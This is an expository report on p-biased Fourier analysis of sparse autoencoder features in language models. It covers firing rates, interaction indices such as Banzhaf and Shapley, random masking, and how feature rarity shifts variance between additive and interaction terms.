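# P-biased Fourier analysis for features that are rarely active

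## Sparse features and why the uniform measure does not fit them

P-biased Fourier analysis is a method for studying functions whose inputs are each either on or off. It splits such a function into a part that adds up the effects of single inputs, a part that depends on pairs of inputs, a part that depends on triples, and so on, and it gives the average size of each part. The "p" is the probability that an input is on. In the best-known version, p is one half, as if each input were set by a coin toss.

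The method is relevant to language models because of sparse autoencoders, a tool from interpretability research, which tries to work out what goes on inside neural networks. A sparse autoencoder describes a model's internal state with up to millions of switches, almost all of which are off for any given piece of text. Treating these switches as fair coin tosses describes them very badly, because about half of them would then be on.

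### What a sparse autoencoder does

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every token, each layer produces an activation vector, a list of a few thousand numbers. The individual numbers are hard to interpret. A common explanation is superposition, in which the model represents far more concepts than the vector has numbers, so each concept gets a direction in the space of activation vectors, and the directions overlap.

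A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those directions in two steps. The encoder takes an activation vector a and computes

s = σ(W_enc a + b_enc),

a much longer list of strengths, none negative and nearly all zero. The decoder then rebuilds the original vector as

â = W_dec s + b_dec,

which is a weighted sum of fixed directions, one for each entry of s. Researchers train the two steps together so that â lands close to a while few entries of s differ from zero. The function σ does the zeroing. In a TopK autoencoder it keeps the k largest entries. In a JumpReLU autoencoder it zeroes every entry below a threshold, which training sets separately for each entry, so the number of survivors varies from token to token.

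A feature is one entry of s together with its direction. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2025) calls these units "latents" and keeps "feature" for the concept that the model supposedly represents. Most of the literature uses "feature" for both, but here it always means the unit of the autoencoder. Many features have a meaning that people can recognise. For example, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) describes one in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge.

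To convert feature strengths to on/off values, let y_i be 1 when feature i is active on a token and 0 when it is not. The firing rate p_i is the fraction of tokens on which y_i = 1. The average number of features active on a token is L, which papers often write as L0. L is the sum of all the firing rates, whether or not the features fire independently. If all n features have the same rate p, then L = np. Even when the rates differ, L/n is the average rate, and nearly every release states both L and n.

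### How often real features fire

Gemma Scope 2 is a set of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 3 models. Its dictionaries have from about 16,000 to about a million features, and the targets for selected layers were 10, 50 or 150 active features per token. In *Qwen-Scope*, the Qwen Team (2026) released TopK dictionaries for seven Qwen models, with 50 or 100 features active per token. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained JumpReLU dictionaries for three Qwen3 models and report targets of 80 and 160 active features.

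| Dictionary | Features (n) | Active per token (L) | Average firing rate (L/n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| McDougall and colleagues, smallest | 16k | 10 to 150 | 0.06% to 0.9% |
| McDougall and colleagues, largest | 1m | 10 to 150 | 0.001% to 0.014% |
| *Qwen-Scope* | 32k to 128k | 50 or 100 | 0.06% to 0.3% |
| He and colleagues | 16k and 65k | 80 or 160 | 0.12% to 1% |
| Templeton and colleagues, largest | 34m | under 300 | under 0.0009% |

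The last row and the 16-million-feature dictionary for GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* are both from 2024. The newer open releases are smaller. Across the table, width varies by a factor of about two thousand while L stays between ten and a few hundred, so features are rarer in wider dictionaries.

Dead features, which never fire, can distort these averages. In the 34-million dictionary, about 65% of the features did not fire in a sample of ten million tokens, so the average rate among the rest was nearly three times what the table implies. This distortion matters less now. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports shares of dead features from under 5% to over 95% across models of language, images, proteins and genomes, but it also reports at least one dictionary with no dead features for every language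 model in the comparison. The Qwen Team reports a negligible number of dead features in almost all of its dictionaries.

Firing rates also vary widely around the average. McDougall and colleagues counted firings over 50,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens each and found that most features fire rarely, with a long tail of frequent ones. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports that a handful of features in one specialised model fired on almost all of 500,000 samples, while one of the easiest to interpret, for a raised half of the diaphragm, fired on 159 (0.03%).

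*SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on artificial data, uses a power law by default: the i-th most common feature fires at a rate proportional to 1/i^α, because concepts in natural data seem to follow such laws. In a rough calculation with α = 1, a million features, L = 100 and every rate capped at 1, nearly 80 features fire on more than a tenth of tokens, and they make up a quarter of the features active on an average token. The median feature fires on 0.0016% of tokens, about a sixth of the average rate. These figures rest on an assumed exponent and aren't measurements, but they show that a dictionary's average firing rate may be a poor guide to how often a particular feature fires.

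### The features that are not sparse

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied dense features, which they define as those active on more than 10% of tokens. They worked mainly with 16,384-feature dictionaries for the model Gemma 2 2B. Some dense features track a token's position in its sentence or paragraph, and others help regulate how uncertain the model's prediction is. Near the output, some features promote every next token that starts with a given letter. The one for R fires on 16% of tokens, while a narrower one for words starting with "br" fires on 0.6%. At that layer, 21 letter features were dense. They made up a fifth of the dense features, which implies about 105 in total, well under 1% of the dictionary. Because each is active on more than 10% of tokens, together they account for at least ten of the active features on an average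 token.

Sun and colleagues tested whether dense features are an accident of training the autoencoder. They deleted the subspace that the dense features span from the activation vectors, then trained a new autoencoder on what was left. It learned far fewer dense features. When they instead deleted the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary features, the new autoencoder learned dense features again. So the density seems to come from the language model itself. They say they have explained less than half of the dense features, and some of the rest may be noisy mixtures of rarer ones.

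Gemma Scope 2 instead penalizes frequent features during training. An aggressive version of the penalty removes every feature active more than 10% of the time. The resulting dictionary fits a theory of rare features better. But if Sun and colleagues are right, the signal is still in the model, and the penalty only forces the autoencoder to represent it differently.

### What it means for two features to interact

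Features matter because they affect later quantities, such as a logit (the model's score for a candidate next token) or the strength of a feature in a later layer. We treat such a quantity as a function f of the switches.

Suppose that turning on feature 1 alone raises a logit by 2, and turning on feature 2 alone raises it by 1. If turning on both raises it by 3, the features don't interact. If it rises by 5, the extra 2 belongs to neither feature separately. With all other features held fixed, the interaction of the pair is

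f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0),

and the features interact when this differs from zero. An interaction of order three is whatever remains after one has accounted for all single effects and all pairs, and higher orders continue in the same way. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) turns the idea into a single score: the fraction of the variance in a model's behaviour that the best additive approximation fails to explain.

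If features affected the logits only additively, a model would be fairly easy to describe, with one number per feature for each logit. Such a description leaves out interactions. McDougall and colleagues cite modelling interactions among features in different layers as a reason to build tools that span several layers.

Researchers can do plenty of useful work without a list of interactions. When a Qwen model slipped Chinese text into an English answer, the Qwen Team fixed it by suppressing a single feature. A researcher can also try to explain one behaviour by looking for a circuit, a small part of the network that causes it. But findings from one case may not apply to the next. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits of individual neurons for 1,000 examples of each of six tasks. They kept the neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples,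 and in the median case these covered only about 4% of an example's circuit. They also report preliminary evidence that circuits made of features do no better at being both consistent within a task and specific to it.

Somebody who wants to understand a whole model may therefore want a list of feature interactions that holds for all text. A claim such as "no combination of features sets off this behaviour" covers every combination, including those that no test prompt happened to contain. Such a list could be very long, since a million features form about 500 billion pairs. Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, note that people can examine only a small fraction of even the individual features in a modern dictionary by hand. Before trying to write down the list, it would help to know how much of the model's behaviour comes from interactions and of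 what order, which Fourier analysis can measure.

### The Fourier expansion under the uniform measure

The uniform measure is the distribution in which every switch is on with probability 1/2, independently of the others. To use it, replace each y_i with x_i = 2y_i − 1, which is +1 when the feature is on and −1 when it is off. Any function of n switches then has exactly one expansion of the form

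f = Σ_S c(S) x_S,

where S runs over all 2^n sets of features, x_S is the product of the x_i in S, and c(S) is a number, the Fourier coefficient of S. The empty set contributes a constant.

This expansion is useful because its terms are orthogonal, meaning that x_S x_T averages zero whenever S and T are different sets. Every feature in both sets contributes x_i² = 1, which leaves a product of independent variables that each average zero. Because x_S² also averages 1, the coefficient c(S) is the average of f·x_S, and the variance of f is the sum of c(S)² over all non-empty sets S. The variance therefore splits by set size, with single features supplying the weight at degree 1, pairs the weight at degree 2, and so on. Dropping every term above degree 1 gives the best additive approximation to f.

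Take AND, the function that is 1 when features 1 and 2 are both on and 0 otherwise. As a polynomial in the on/off variables it is the single product y_1y_2. Substituting y_i = (1 + x_i)/2 gives

AND = 1/4 + x_1/4 + x_2/4 + x_1x_2/4.

Under the uniform measure, AND has variance 3/16. The two single terms contribute 2/16 and the pair term contributes 1/16, so even for AND, two-thirds of the variance is additive and only a third is interaction. The best additive approximation in the on/off variables is −1/4 + y_1/2 + y_2/2.

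### Half a million features on at once

*Behavioral Compositionality* uses the uniform measure in its main analysis, where it makes sense because the experimenter actually samples from it. The experimenter selects some features, keeps or removes each with probability 1/2, and records what the model does.

The uniform measure turns each feature on independently with probability 1/2. With a million features, an input drawn this way has about 500,000 of them on, with a standard deviation of 500. A real token has perhaps 100 on, which is almost a thousand standard deviations below the mean, and the chance of drawing 100 or fewer is less than one in 10^300,000. An average under the uniform measure is therefore an average over states that never occur in the language model, in which its activation vector would have to be a sum of about half a million directions.

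The expansion holds on every input, including sparse ones, but it is awkward for sparse inputs. When both features are off, the formula for AND gives 1/4 − 1/4 − 1/4 + 1/4, four terms of equal size that cancel to zero. A feature that is off enters as −1, so no term with a non-zero coefficient is ever zero, and on a real token nearly all of a million features are off.

The averages fit sparse features less well. Suppose each of the two features fires independently on one token in 10,000. Both are then off on about 99.98% of tokens, where AND is 0 but the best additive approximation under the uniform measure gives −1/4. Its mean squared error on text is about 1/16, while always guessing zero would give 10^−8, about six million times smaller. The approximation is useless for text because it was optimized for fair coin tosses, and the split into two-thirds and one-third depends on the same assumption.

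The fix is to rebuild the expansion from variables suited to a switch that is on with small probability p. From here on, the running example has n = 1,000,000 features and L = 100, so p = 0.0001. The width matches the largest Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries, and L falls within their range. According to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), L is also close to 100 in the earlier Gemma Scope dictionaries that researchers treat as standard.

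As a first approximation, we can treat the features in the example as firing independently and at the same rate. The number active on a token then averages 100, with a standard deviation of about 10. A given feature fires on average once in 10,000 tokens, and a given pair fires together once in 100 million. Neither assumption holds for real text, where rates differ by orders of magnitude and related features tend to fire together.

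## The Fourier basis when each feature is on with probability p

Under the p-biased measure, each feature is on with probability p, independently of the others. Mathematicians use Fourier analysis under this measure to study random graphs, in which each possible edge is present with probability p. O'Donnell (2014), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, notes that the interesting values of p in this setting are often very close to 0. For example, a random graph on a million vertices goes from almost surely disconnected to almost surely connected when p is around 0.000014.

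### Centring and scaling one feature

The variable x_i = 2y_i − 1 worked for coin tosses because it averages 0 and its square averages 1. We want a variable with the same two properties when the feature is on with probability p. Since y_i has mean p and variance p(1−p), we subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation:

φ_i = (y_i − p) / √(p(1−p)).

At p = 1/2 this function is x_i again. In general it equals √((1−p)/p) when the feature is on and −√(p/(1−p)) when it is off. In the running example, with p = 0.0001, these values are about 100 and about −0.01. Weighted by how often each occurs, they average to zero. The mean square is 1, and 99.99% of it comes from the one token in 10,000 on which the feature is on.

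An inactive feature now has the value −0.01 instead of −1, which is closer to the zero we want for sparse inputs. These small values still add up because there are so many inactive features. If we sum φ_i over the whole dictionary on a typical token, the 100 active features contribute about 10,000 and the 999,900 inactive ones contribute about −10,000.

O'Donnell instead writes −1 for on and +1 for off. This variable is 1 − 2y_i, with mean μ = 1 − 2p and standard deviation σ = 2√(p(1−p)), so centring and scaling it gives −φ_i. Coefficients in O'Donnell's textbook therefore differ from the ones here by a factor of (−1)^|S|, where |S| is the number of features in the set S, but their squares are the same. *A Lower Bound for the Fourier Entropy of Boolean Functions* (Chang, 2025) uses the same 0/1 form as this report.

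### Products over sets of features

For a set S of features, let φ_S be the product of φ_i over the features i in S, with φ_∅ = 1. These products are orthonormal, meaning that φ_S φ_T averages 0 when S and T differ and 1 when they are the same.

The proof for coin tosses also works here. The features fire independently, so the average of φ_S φ_T is a product of averages, with a factor of 1 for each feature in both sets and a factor of 0 for each feature in only one.

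The argument uses only independence, mean zero and variance one, so the features don't need to share a firing rate. Feature i can have its own p_i, with φ_i = (y_i − p_i)/√(p_i(1−p_i)). For the dense feature for the letter R, which fires on 16% of tokens, φ_i is 2.3 when the feature is on and −0.44 when it is off.

One convenient property of the uniform case does disappear. There, x_i² equals 1 on every input, so the product of two basis functions is always another basis function. With p = 0.0001, φ_i² is about 10,000 when the feature is on and about 0.0001 when it is off. It satisfies

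φ_i² = 1 + [(1−2p)/√(p(1−p))] φ_i,

and the factor in front of φ_i is about 100. O’Donnell warns readers about this difference, because the notation for the two cases looks nearly identical.

There are 2^n sets S, and a function of n switches has 2^n values, so every function has exactly one expansion

f = Σ_S c_p(S) φ_S, where c_p(S) = E_p[f φ_S].

Here E_p means the average under the p-biased measure, and c_p(S) is the p-biased Fourier coefficient of S. If we square the expansion and average it, every cross term vanishes, which leaves Parseval's identity:

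E_p[f²] = Σ_S c_p(S)².

As before, the variance of f is the sum of its squared Fourier coefficients over the non-empty sets, and grouping these terms by set size gives the weight at each degree.

Dropping every term above degree k gives the polynomial of degree at most k that approximates f with the smallest mean squared error under the p-biased measure. This fixes the problem with AND. The best additive approximation to y_1y_2 is now −p² + p y_1 + p y_2, which reduces to the earlier formula at p = 1/2. At p = 0.0001, its mean squared error is about 10^−8.

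### Each coefficient is an averaged difference

The formula c_p(S) = E_p[f φ_S] is hard to interpret directly, because it isn't obvious what multiplying f by φ_S has to do with interaction. For a pair of features with p = 0.0001, φ_S is 9,999 when both are on, −1 when only one is on, and 0.0001 when neither is.

Start with a single feature i and fix the states of all the others. Averaging f φ_i over the two states of feature i gives

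p √((1−p)/p) f(on) − (1−p) √(p/(1−p)) f(off) = √(p(1−p)) [f(on) − f(off)].

The on state is rare, but φ_i is large enough there to offset this, so both terms have the same factor. The coefficient of feature i is √(p(1−p)) times the change in f when we switch feature i on, averaged over the other features.

For a larger set S, we repeat the step for each member. Each one contributes another factor of √(p(1−p)) and another difference between on and off. Let R be the set of features outside S that are on, which we can call the background. The repeated difference is

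D_S f(R) = Σ_{C⊆S} (−1)^{|S|−|C|} f(R ∪ C),

where f(R ∪ C) is the value of f when exactly the features in R and C are on. For a pair, this is the interaction defined earlier, computed with the features in R on. Averaging over backgrounds gives

c_p(S) = [p(1−p)]^{|S|/2} E_p[D_S f(R)].

*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* proves this formula for functions of sparse autoencoder features. If each feature i has its own rate p_i, the factor in front becomes the product of √(p_i(1−p_i)) over the features i in S.

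The formula separates two things that the coefficient mixes together. The average difference is in the units of f, such as logits, and measures how strongly the features in S interact. The factor in front depends only on p and the size of S. At p = 1/2 it is 1/2 for a single feature and 1/4 for a pair, while at p = 0.0001 it is about 0.01 for a single feature and 0.0001 for a pair. Dividing it out leaves the rescaled coefficient,

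I_p(S) = c_p(S) / [p(1−p)]^{|S|/2} = E_p[D_S f(R)].

### A worked example with two features

Suppose that f = b_1y_1 + b_2y_2 + b_12y_1y_2. Write s for √(p(1−p)), so that y_i = p + sφ_i. Substituting this and collecting terms gives

f = [(b_1 + b_2)p + b_12p²] + s(b_1 + b_12p)φ_1 + s(b_2 + b_12p)φ_2 + s²b_12φ_1φ_2.

We can check the coefficient of φ_1 against the averaged difference. Switching on feature 1 raises f by b_1 if feature 2 is off and by b_1 + b_12 if it is on. Feature 2 is on with probability p, so the average rise is b_1 + b_12p, and multiplying by s gives the coefficient of φ_1.

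In the logit example from earlier, b_1 = 2, b_2 = 1 and b_12 = 2.

| Quantity | p = 1/2 | p = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of f | 2 | 0.0003 |
| Coefficient of feature 1 | 1.5 | 0.02 |
| Coefficient of feature 2 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Coefficient of the pair | 0.5 | 0.0002 |
| Variance of f | 3.5 | 0.0005 |
| Pair's share of the variance | 7.1% | 0.008% |
| Rescaled coefficient of feature 1 | 3 | 2.0002 |
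| Rescaled coefficient of the pair | 2 | 2 |

The function is the same in both columns, and the interaction adds 2 to the logit whenever both features are on. The interaction's share of the variance falls by a factor of almost 900 because both features are on together much less often. A strong interaction can therefore have a small Fourier coefficient when p is small, so it helps to look at the rescaled coefficient as well.

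### What the choice of p selects

The rescaled coefficient I_p(S) averages the same difference for every p. The value of p only affects how many of the other features are on while we switch the features in S.

As p goes to 0, the background becomes empty. The rescaled coefficient becomes D_S f(∅), the alternating difference with everything outside S off. This is the on/off coefficient m(S), the coefficient of the product y_S when we write f as an ordinary polynomial in the 0/1 variables:

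f = Σ_S m(S) y_S.

In the two-feature example, the on/off coefficients are b_1, b_2 and b_12. The function f determines them exactly, whatever the probability distribution.

At p = 1/2, every background is equally likely, and the rescaled coefficient is the Banzhaf interaction index. The index comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how much each player in a group contributes to the result. John Banzhaf proposed the original index in 1965 to measure individual voters' power under weighted voting, and later authors extended it to pairs and larger groups.

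The version for other values of p is the weighted Banzhaf interaction index. Marichal and Mathonet (2010), in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*, let each player join a coalition independently with probability p_i and find the polynomial of a given degree that best approximates the coalition's value. They define the index of S as the coefficient of y_S in the best approximation of degree |S|, and prove that it equals the averaged difference from switching the features in S on and off.

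The choice of background can even change the sign of an interaction. Marichal and Mathonet's example is the majority function on three players, which in our setting is 1 when at least two of three features are on:

f = y_1y_2 + y_1y_3 + y_2y_3 − 2y_1y_2y_3.

When feature 3 is off, features 1 and 2 must both be on to have any effect, and the difference for the pair is +1. When feature 3 is on, either one is enough and the second adds nothing, so the difference is −1. The average over feature 3 is 1 − 2p, which is 0.9998 at p = 0.0001 and 0 at p = 1/2. A list of pair interactions computed under the uniform measure, where p = 1/2, would therefore omit this pair, even though the two features interact whether feature 3 is on or off.

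The Shapley interaction index, an older alternative to Banzhaf's index, is the average of I_p(S) over all p from 0 to 1. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) uses this fact to compute Shapley interactions for decision trees. There, I_p(S) is a polynomial in p of fairly low degree, and evaluating it at eight values of p gives the average to within machine rounding error. The average over p is less appealing for sparse features. In a dictionary of a million features, fewer than 1,000 are on average active only when p is below 0.001, which is 0.1% of the range. The Shapley index of a pair in the majority example is also zero, because the positive values of I_p(S) below p = 1/2 cancel the negative values above it.

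The right p depends on what the on/off variables represent. In *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) studied models that score how well a caption matches an image. They kept each image patch and each caption token with probability p, masked the rest, and fitted individual and pairwise effects to the scores. A mostly masked image is unrecognisable, so values of p above 1/2 keep the inputs closer to what the model normally receives.

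In ordinary text, nearly all the features in a dictionary are off, and the natural p is the firing rate. But suppose an experimenter takes one token and removes some of its hundred or so active features. "On" now means that a feature is kept and "off" that it is removed, so the unmodified token has every feature on. Keeping each feature with probability 0.75 stays closer to that token than keeping each with probability 0.5. The appropriate p can therefore be very different for the text distribution and the intervention distribution, even with the same model and features.

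### Moving between different values of p

To connect the rescaled coefficients to the on/off coefficients, take the difference D_S of a single product y_T. If some feature in S is missing from T, switching that feature does nothing and the difference is zero. If T contains all of S, the difference is 1 when the remaining features of T are all on and 0 otherwise. This happens with probability p^{|T|−|S|}. Adding up over all the products in f gives

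I_p(S) = Σ_{T⊇S} m(T) p^{|T|−|S|}.

For the majority function, the pair {1,2} has m = 1 and the triple has m = −2, so the formula correctly gives 1 − 2p.

I_p(S) and m(S) can differ substantially even when p = 0.0001, because the total correction depends on how many other features are on. Each correction has at least one factor of p, so the two are practically equal for a function of a few features. In the running example, however, a given pair belongs to about a million triples. If each triple had an on/off coefficient of δ, together they would change I_p(S) by about 1,000,000 × 0.0001 × δ = 100δ, where 100 is L, the average number of active features. Sets with two extra features are more numerous still, and would add about 5,000δ if they all had coefficient δ. Corrections this large require many higher-order interactions that do not cancel, and a real model may not have them.

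The backgrounds have the same problem. With a million independent features at p = 0.0001, the chance that they are all off is about 4 × 10^−44, so the on/off coefficient measures an interaction in a state that practically never occurs on text. The Banzhaf index also uses states that practically never occur, with about half a million features on. Backgrounds sampled at the actual firing rate have about 100 features on.

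Marichal and Mathonet also give a formula for going from one rate p to another rate q:

I_q(S) = Σ_{T⊇S} I_p(T) (q−p)^{|T|−|S|}.

The function f has the expansion Σ_S I_p(S) Π_{i∈S}(y_i − p). Changing p only moves the centre of the expansion, which is the same operation as rewriting a polynomial in x as a polynomial in x − 3.

The conversion is exact, but it needs the coefficients of all the larger sets. In the majority example, the pair coefficient at p = 1/2 is 0 and the triple coefficient is −2. Moving to q = 0 gives 0 + (−2)(−1/2) = 1, the correct on/off coefficient for the pair. Measurements of only single features and pairs at p = 1/2 are not enough to calculate it. Pairwise results at p = 1/2 therefore apply to rare features only when the higher-order terms are small.

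### What stays the same when p changes

The degree of f, the size of the largest set with a non-zero coefficient, is the same for every p strictly between 0 and 1. Each φ_S is a polynomial of degree |S| in the on/off variables, and each product y_T is a polynomial of degree |T| in the φ_i, so the functions of degree at most d are the same in either basis. If |S| equals the degree of f, no larger set has a non-zero coefficient, so I_p(S) = m(S) at every p, which is why the pair's rescaled coefficient was 2 in both columns of the table.

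Below the top degree, the list of non-zero coefficients can change with p. The majority function has degree 3 at every p, but its pair coefficients vanish only at p = 1/2. The number of terms can also grow quickly. A product of ten features has one non-zero on/off coefficient, but expanding each factor as p + sφ_i produces 2^10 = 1,024 non-zero terms. At small p, most of the variance belongs to the term of degree ten, because each replacement of sφ_i by p multiplies the coefficient by about √p.

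Exact degree is also hard to measure reliably, because a coefficient of 10^−12 at degree 50 gives a function degree 50 even though no experiment would detect it. The weight at each degree is usually more informative and, unlike the degree, depends on p.

### Random masking as a change of p

Deleting features at random has a simple effect on all of these expansions. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) studies a smoothed classifier that keeps each feature with probability λ, removes the rest, and averages the original classifier's output over many such random masks. The paper examines whether this smoothing makes a prediction more stable when someone adds a few features to its explanation.

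If a feature is on with probability q and survives the mask with probability λ, it is on after masking with probability λq. To end up with rate p, we therefore have to start from p/λ. Jin and colleagues show that smoothing turns the basis function φ_S for rate p into

[(λ−p)/(1−p)]^{|S|/2}

times the basis function for rate p/λ, provided λ is at least p. When p is much smaller than λ, the factor is close to λ^{|S|/2}. With λ = 1/2, a pair's squared coefficient shrinks to about a quarter, and a triple's shrinks to about an eighth.

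Smoothing has an even simpler effect on the on/off coefficients. The mask keeps the product y_T only if it keeps every feature in T, so smoothing multiplies m(T) by λ^{|T|} and does not change the basis. Jin and colleagues found the algebra in the p-biased basis cumbersome and used the on/off form for their stability results.

With a sparse autoencoder, an experimenter can lower the rate at which features are active by randomly masking the features that text activates. Suppose that features fire independently with rate 0.0001 and the experimenter removes each active feature with probability 1/2 on a large sample of tokens. The model then receives inputs from the p-biased measure with p = 0.00005, and the average number of active features falls from 100 to 50. By varying the removal probability, the experimenter can measure the same function at any rate below the natural one. Reaching a higher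 rate would require switching on features that the text did not activate.

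## What rarity does to degree and influence

How close a function is to additive depends on how often its inputs are on. Under the uniform measure, AND and OR have the same proportions of additive and interaction variance. When features are rare, almost all of the variance of an OR is additive, while almost all of the variance of an AND comes from interaction.

### AND, OR and parity

The AND of k features is 1 when all k are on. As a polynomial it is the product y_1…y_k. Substituting y_i = p + sφ_i, where s = √(p(1−p)) as before, gives

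AND = Π_i (p + sφ_i).

To find the coefficient of a set with j members, take sφ_i from the factors in the set and p from the others. The coefficient is s^j p^{k−j}, and its square is p^k (1−p)^j p^{k−j}. There are C(k,j) sets of that size, where C(k,j) is the number of ways to choose j things from k, so

weight at degree j = p^k × C(k,j) (1−p)^j p^{k−j}.

Everything after p^k is the binomial probability of j heads in k tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability 1−p. For small p, nearly every toss is a head, so nearly all the weight is at degree k. But the weights add up to only p^k, which is 10^−12 for three features at p = 0.0001. Of that total, 99.97% is at degree 3.

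The OR of k features is 1 when at least one is on. It equals 1 − Π_i (1−y_i), and each factor 1−y_i is (1−p) − sφ_i. The same steps give, for j at least 1,

weight at degree j = (1−p)^k × C(k,j) p^j (1−p)^{k−j}.

Suppose each of k features is active with probability p. When kp is small, if any features are active, there is usually just one, so most of the variance is at degree 1. But for an OR of 10,000 features with p = 0.0001, kp is 1, and only 58% of the variance is at degree 1, with another 29% at degree 2.

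Parity records whether the number of active features is even or odd. For two features it is XOR. If we write +1 for even and −1 for odd, the parity of k features is the product of the factors 1−2y_i, each of which equals (1−2p) − 2sφ_i. Since (1−2p)² and 4p(1−p) add up to 1, the weight at degree j is the probability of getting j heads in k tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability 4p(1−p). The constant is degree 0. At p = 1/2 the coin always lands heads, so all the weight is at degree k and parity is purely an interaction among all k features. With a few rare features, almost all the weight is on the constant, because usually no feature is active and the parity is even. Most of the remaining weight is at degree 1.

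The table compares the three functions of two features, with outputs of 0 and 1. Writing parity as 0/1 instead of ±1 divides its variance by four but does not change the shares. An activation rate of 0.001 is typical of the narrower dictionaries.

| Function | Variance, p = 1/2 | Pair's share, p = 1/2 | Variance, p = 0.001 | Pair's share, p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.19 | 1/3 | 0.000001 | 0.998 |
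| OR | 0.19 | 1/3 | 0.002 | 0.0005 |
| XOR | 0.25 | 1 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

### Why AND and OR part ways

OR is AND with on and off swapped in both the inputs and the output, since at least one of two features is on exactly when they are not both off. The swap changes a firing rate of p to 1−p, which makes no difference at p = 1/2 but at p = 0.001 turns a rare feature into one that is on 99.9% of the time. An OR of rare features therefore has the same weights as an AND of features that are almost always on, and such an AND mostly responds to single features turning off.

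The on/off polynomials show what has changed:

AND = y_1y_2, OR = y_1 + y_2 − y_1y_2, XOR = y_1 + y_2 − 2y_1y_2.

The interactions in AND and OR are equally strong but have opposite signs, and the pair's weight is p²(1−p)² in both for every p. Their shares of variance in the table, 0.998 for AND and 0.0005 for OR, differ because the single effects differ. Switching on feature 1 changes AND only if feature 2 is on, so its average effect is p. It changes OR only if feature 2 is off, so its average effect is 1−p. A share of variance is therefore a poor way to compare the strength of interactions in different functions.

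OR, XOR and the sum y_1 + y_2 agree on every token where at most one of the two features is on. At p = 0.001, that is all but one token in a million. Ordinary text therefore contains very little evidence about which of the three a model computes.

### The same argument in genetics

Geneticists have argued about this for decades, with gene variants in place of features and variant frequency in place of firing rate. They call interaction between genes epistasis. *Why epistasis is important for tackling complex human disease genetics* distinguishes biological epistasis, which is about how genes act, from statistical epistasis, which is about variance. Only statistical epistasis depends on how common the variants are. Similarly, the Fourier weight depends on the firing rate, while the on/off coefficient does not.

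Hill, Goddard and Visscher (2008), in *Data and Theory Point to Mainly Additive Genetic Variance for Complex Traits*, tried to explain why most genetic variance looks additive even though genes interact in networks. Across 86 traits in Australian twin studies, the correlation averaged 0.58 between identical twins and 0.29 between non-identical twins, which is the two-to-one ratio that purely additive genetic effects would produce.

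Hill and colleagues explain this by the fact that most variants are either rare or nearly universal. In one of their models, a trait depends on whether two genes match, much like parity. None of the trait's variance is additive when every variant has a frequency of one half. The additive share is 88% at a frequency of 0.1 and approaches 100% as the variants get rarer. Other models behave more like AND and have a low additive share at some extreme frequencies. But they found that the total variance is also low at those frequencies, so these cases contribute little to the total across many genes.

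That last step assumes that large-variance cases are as common as small-variance ones. It would not make a collection of ANDs of rare features additive, because all of those features are usually off. The number of interacting genes also matters. When a variant at any one of 100 genes is enough to produce the trait, the additive share in their calculations is practically zero for every distribution of frequencies they tried. A result about two genes or features may therefore not hold for a function of many.

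### A function of the whole dictionary

A logit can depend on all the features in a dictionary, and then the tiny contributions of individual pairs add up. Suppose that the on/off coefficients of sets of d features have a typical size c_d and random signs. There are about n^d/d! such sets. Each contributes about p^d c_d² to the variance, because the squared factor in front of its average difference is [p(1−p)]^d. Multiplying the two and using L = np gives

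variance from order d ≈ c_d² L^d / d!.

Because the signs are random, the corrections from larger sets mostly cancel, so we can use on/off coefficients here instead of rescaled ones. In the running example, where L = 100 and p = 0.0001, the triples change a pair's rescaled coefficient by only about 0.1c_3.

The factor L^d/d! is the average number of sets of d features that are all on for a given token. With 100 features on, there are about 5,000 active pairs.

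| Order d | Sets in the dictionary | Sets fully on, per token | Variance from one set | c_d/c_1 needed to match the single effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^6 | 100 | 10^−4 c_1² | 1 |
| 2 | 5 × 10^11 | 5,000 | 10^−8 c_2² | 1/7 |
| 3 | 1.7 × 10^17 | 170,000 | 10^−12 c_3² | 1/41 |
| 4 | 4 × 10^22 | 4 million | 10^−16 c_4² | 1/204 |

Pairs contribute more variance than single effects once c_2 exceeds √(2/L) times c_1, or about a seventh of c_1. If the typical pair interaction were as strong as the typical single effect, pairs would contribute 50 times as much variance as single effects, though any particular pair would supply only one part in 500 billion of the pairwise total. In the worked example of two features, the pair supplied only 0.008% of the variance because an active feature had just one other feature to interact with, and that feature was almost always off. In a full dictionary,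 an active feature has about 100 other active features to interact with on every token.

Suppose the typical coefficient at each order is r times the one at the order before, so that c_d = r^{d−1} c_1. The variance from order d is then proportional to (r²L)^d/d!. With L = 100 and r = 0.1, r²L is 1, and single effects supply 58% of the variance. With r = 0.01 they supply 99.5%. With r = 1, most of the variance comes from interactions among roughly 100 features at a time. The additive part dominates when r²L is small, so rarity alone doesn't make a function of the whole dictionary additive. The width of the dictionary and the firing rate matter only through L, so a dictionary ten times as wide with the same L would have the same split if the coefficients kept the same typical sizes.

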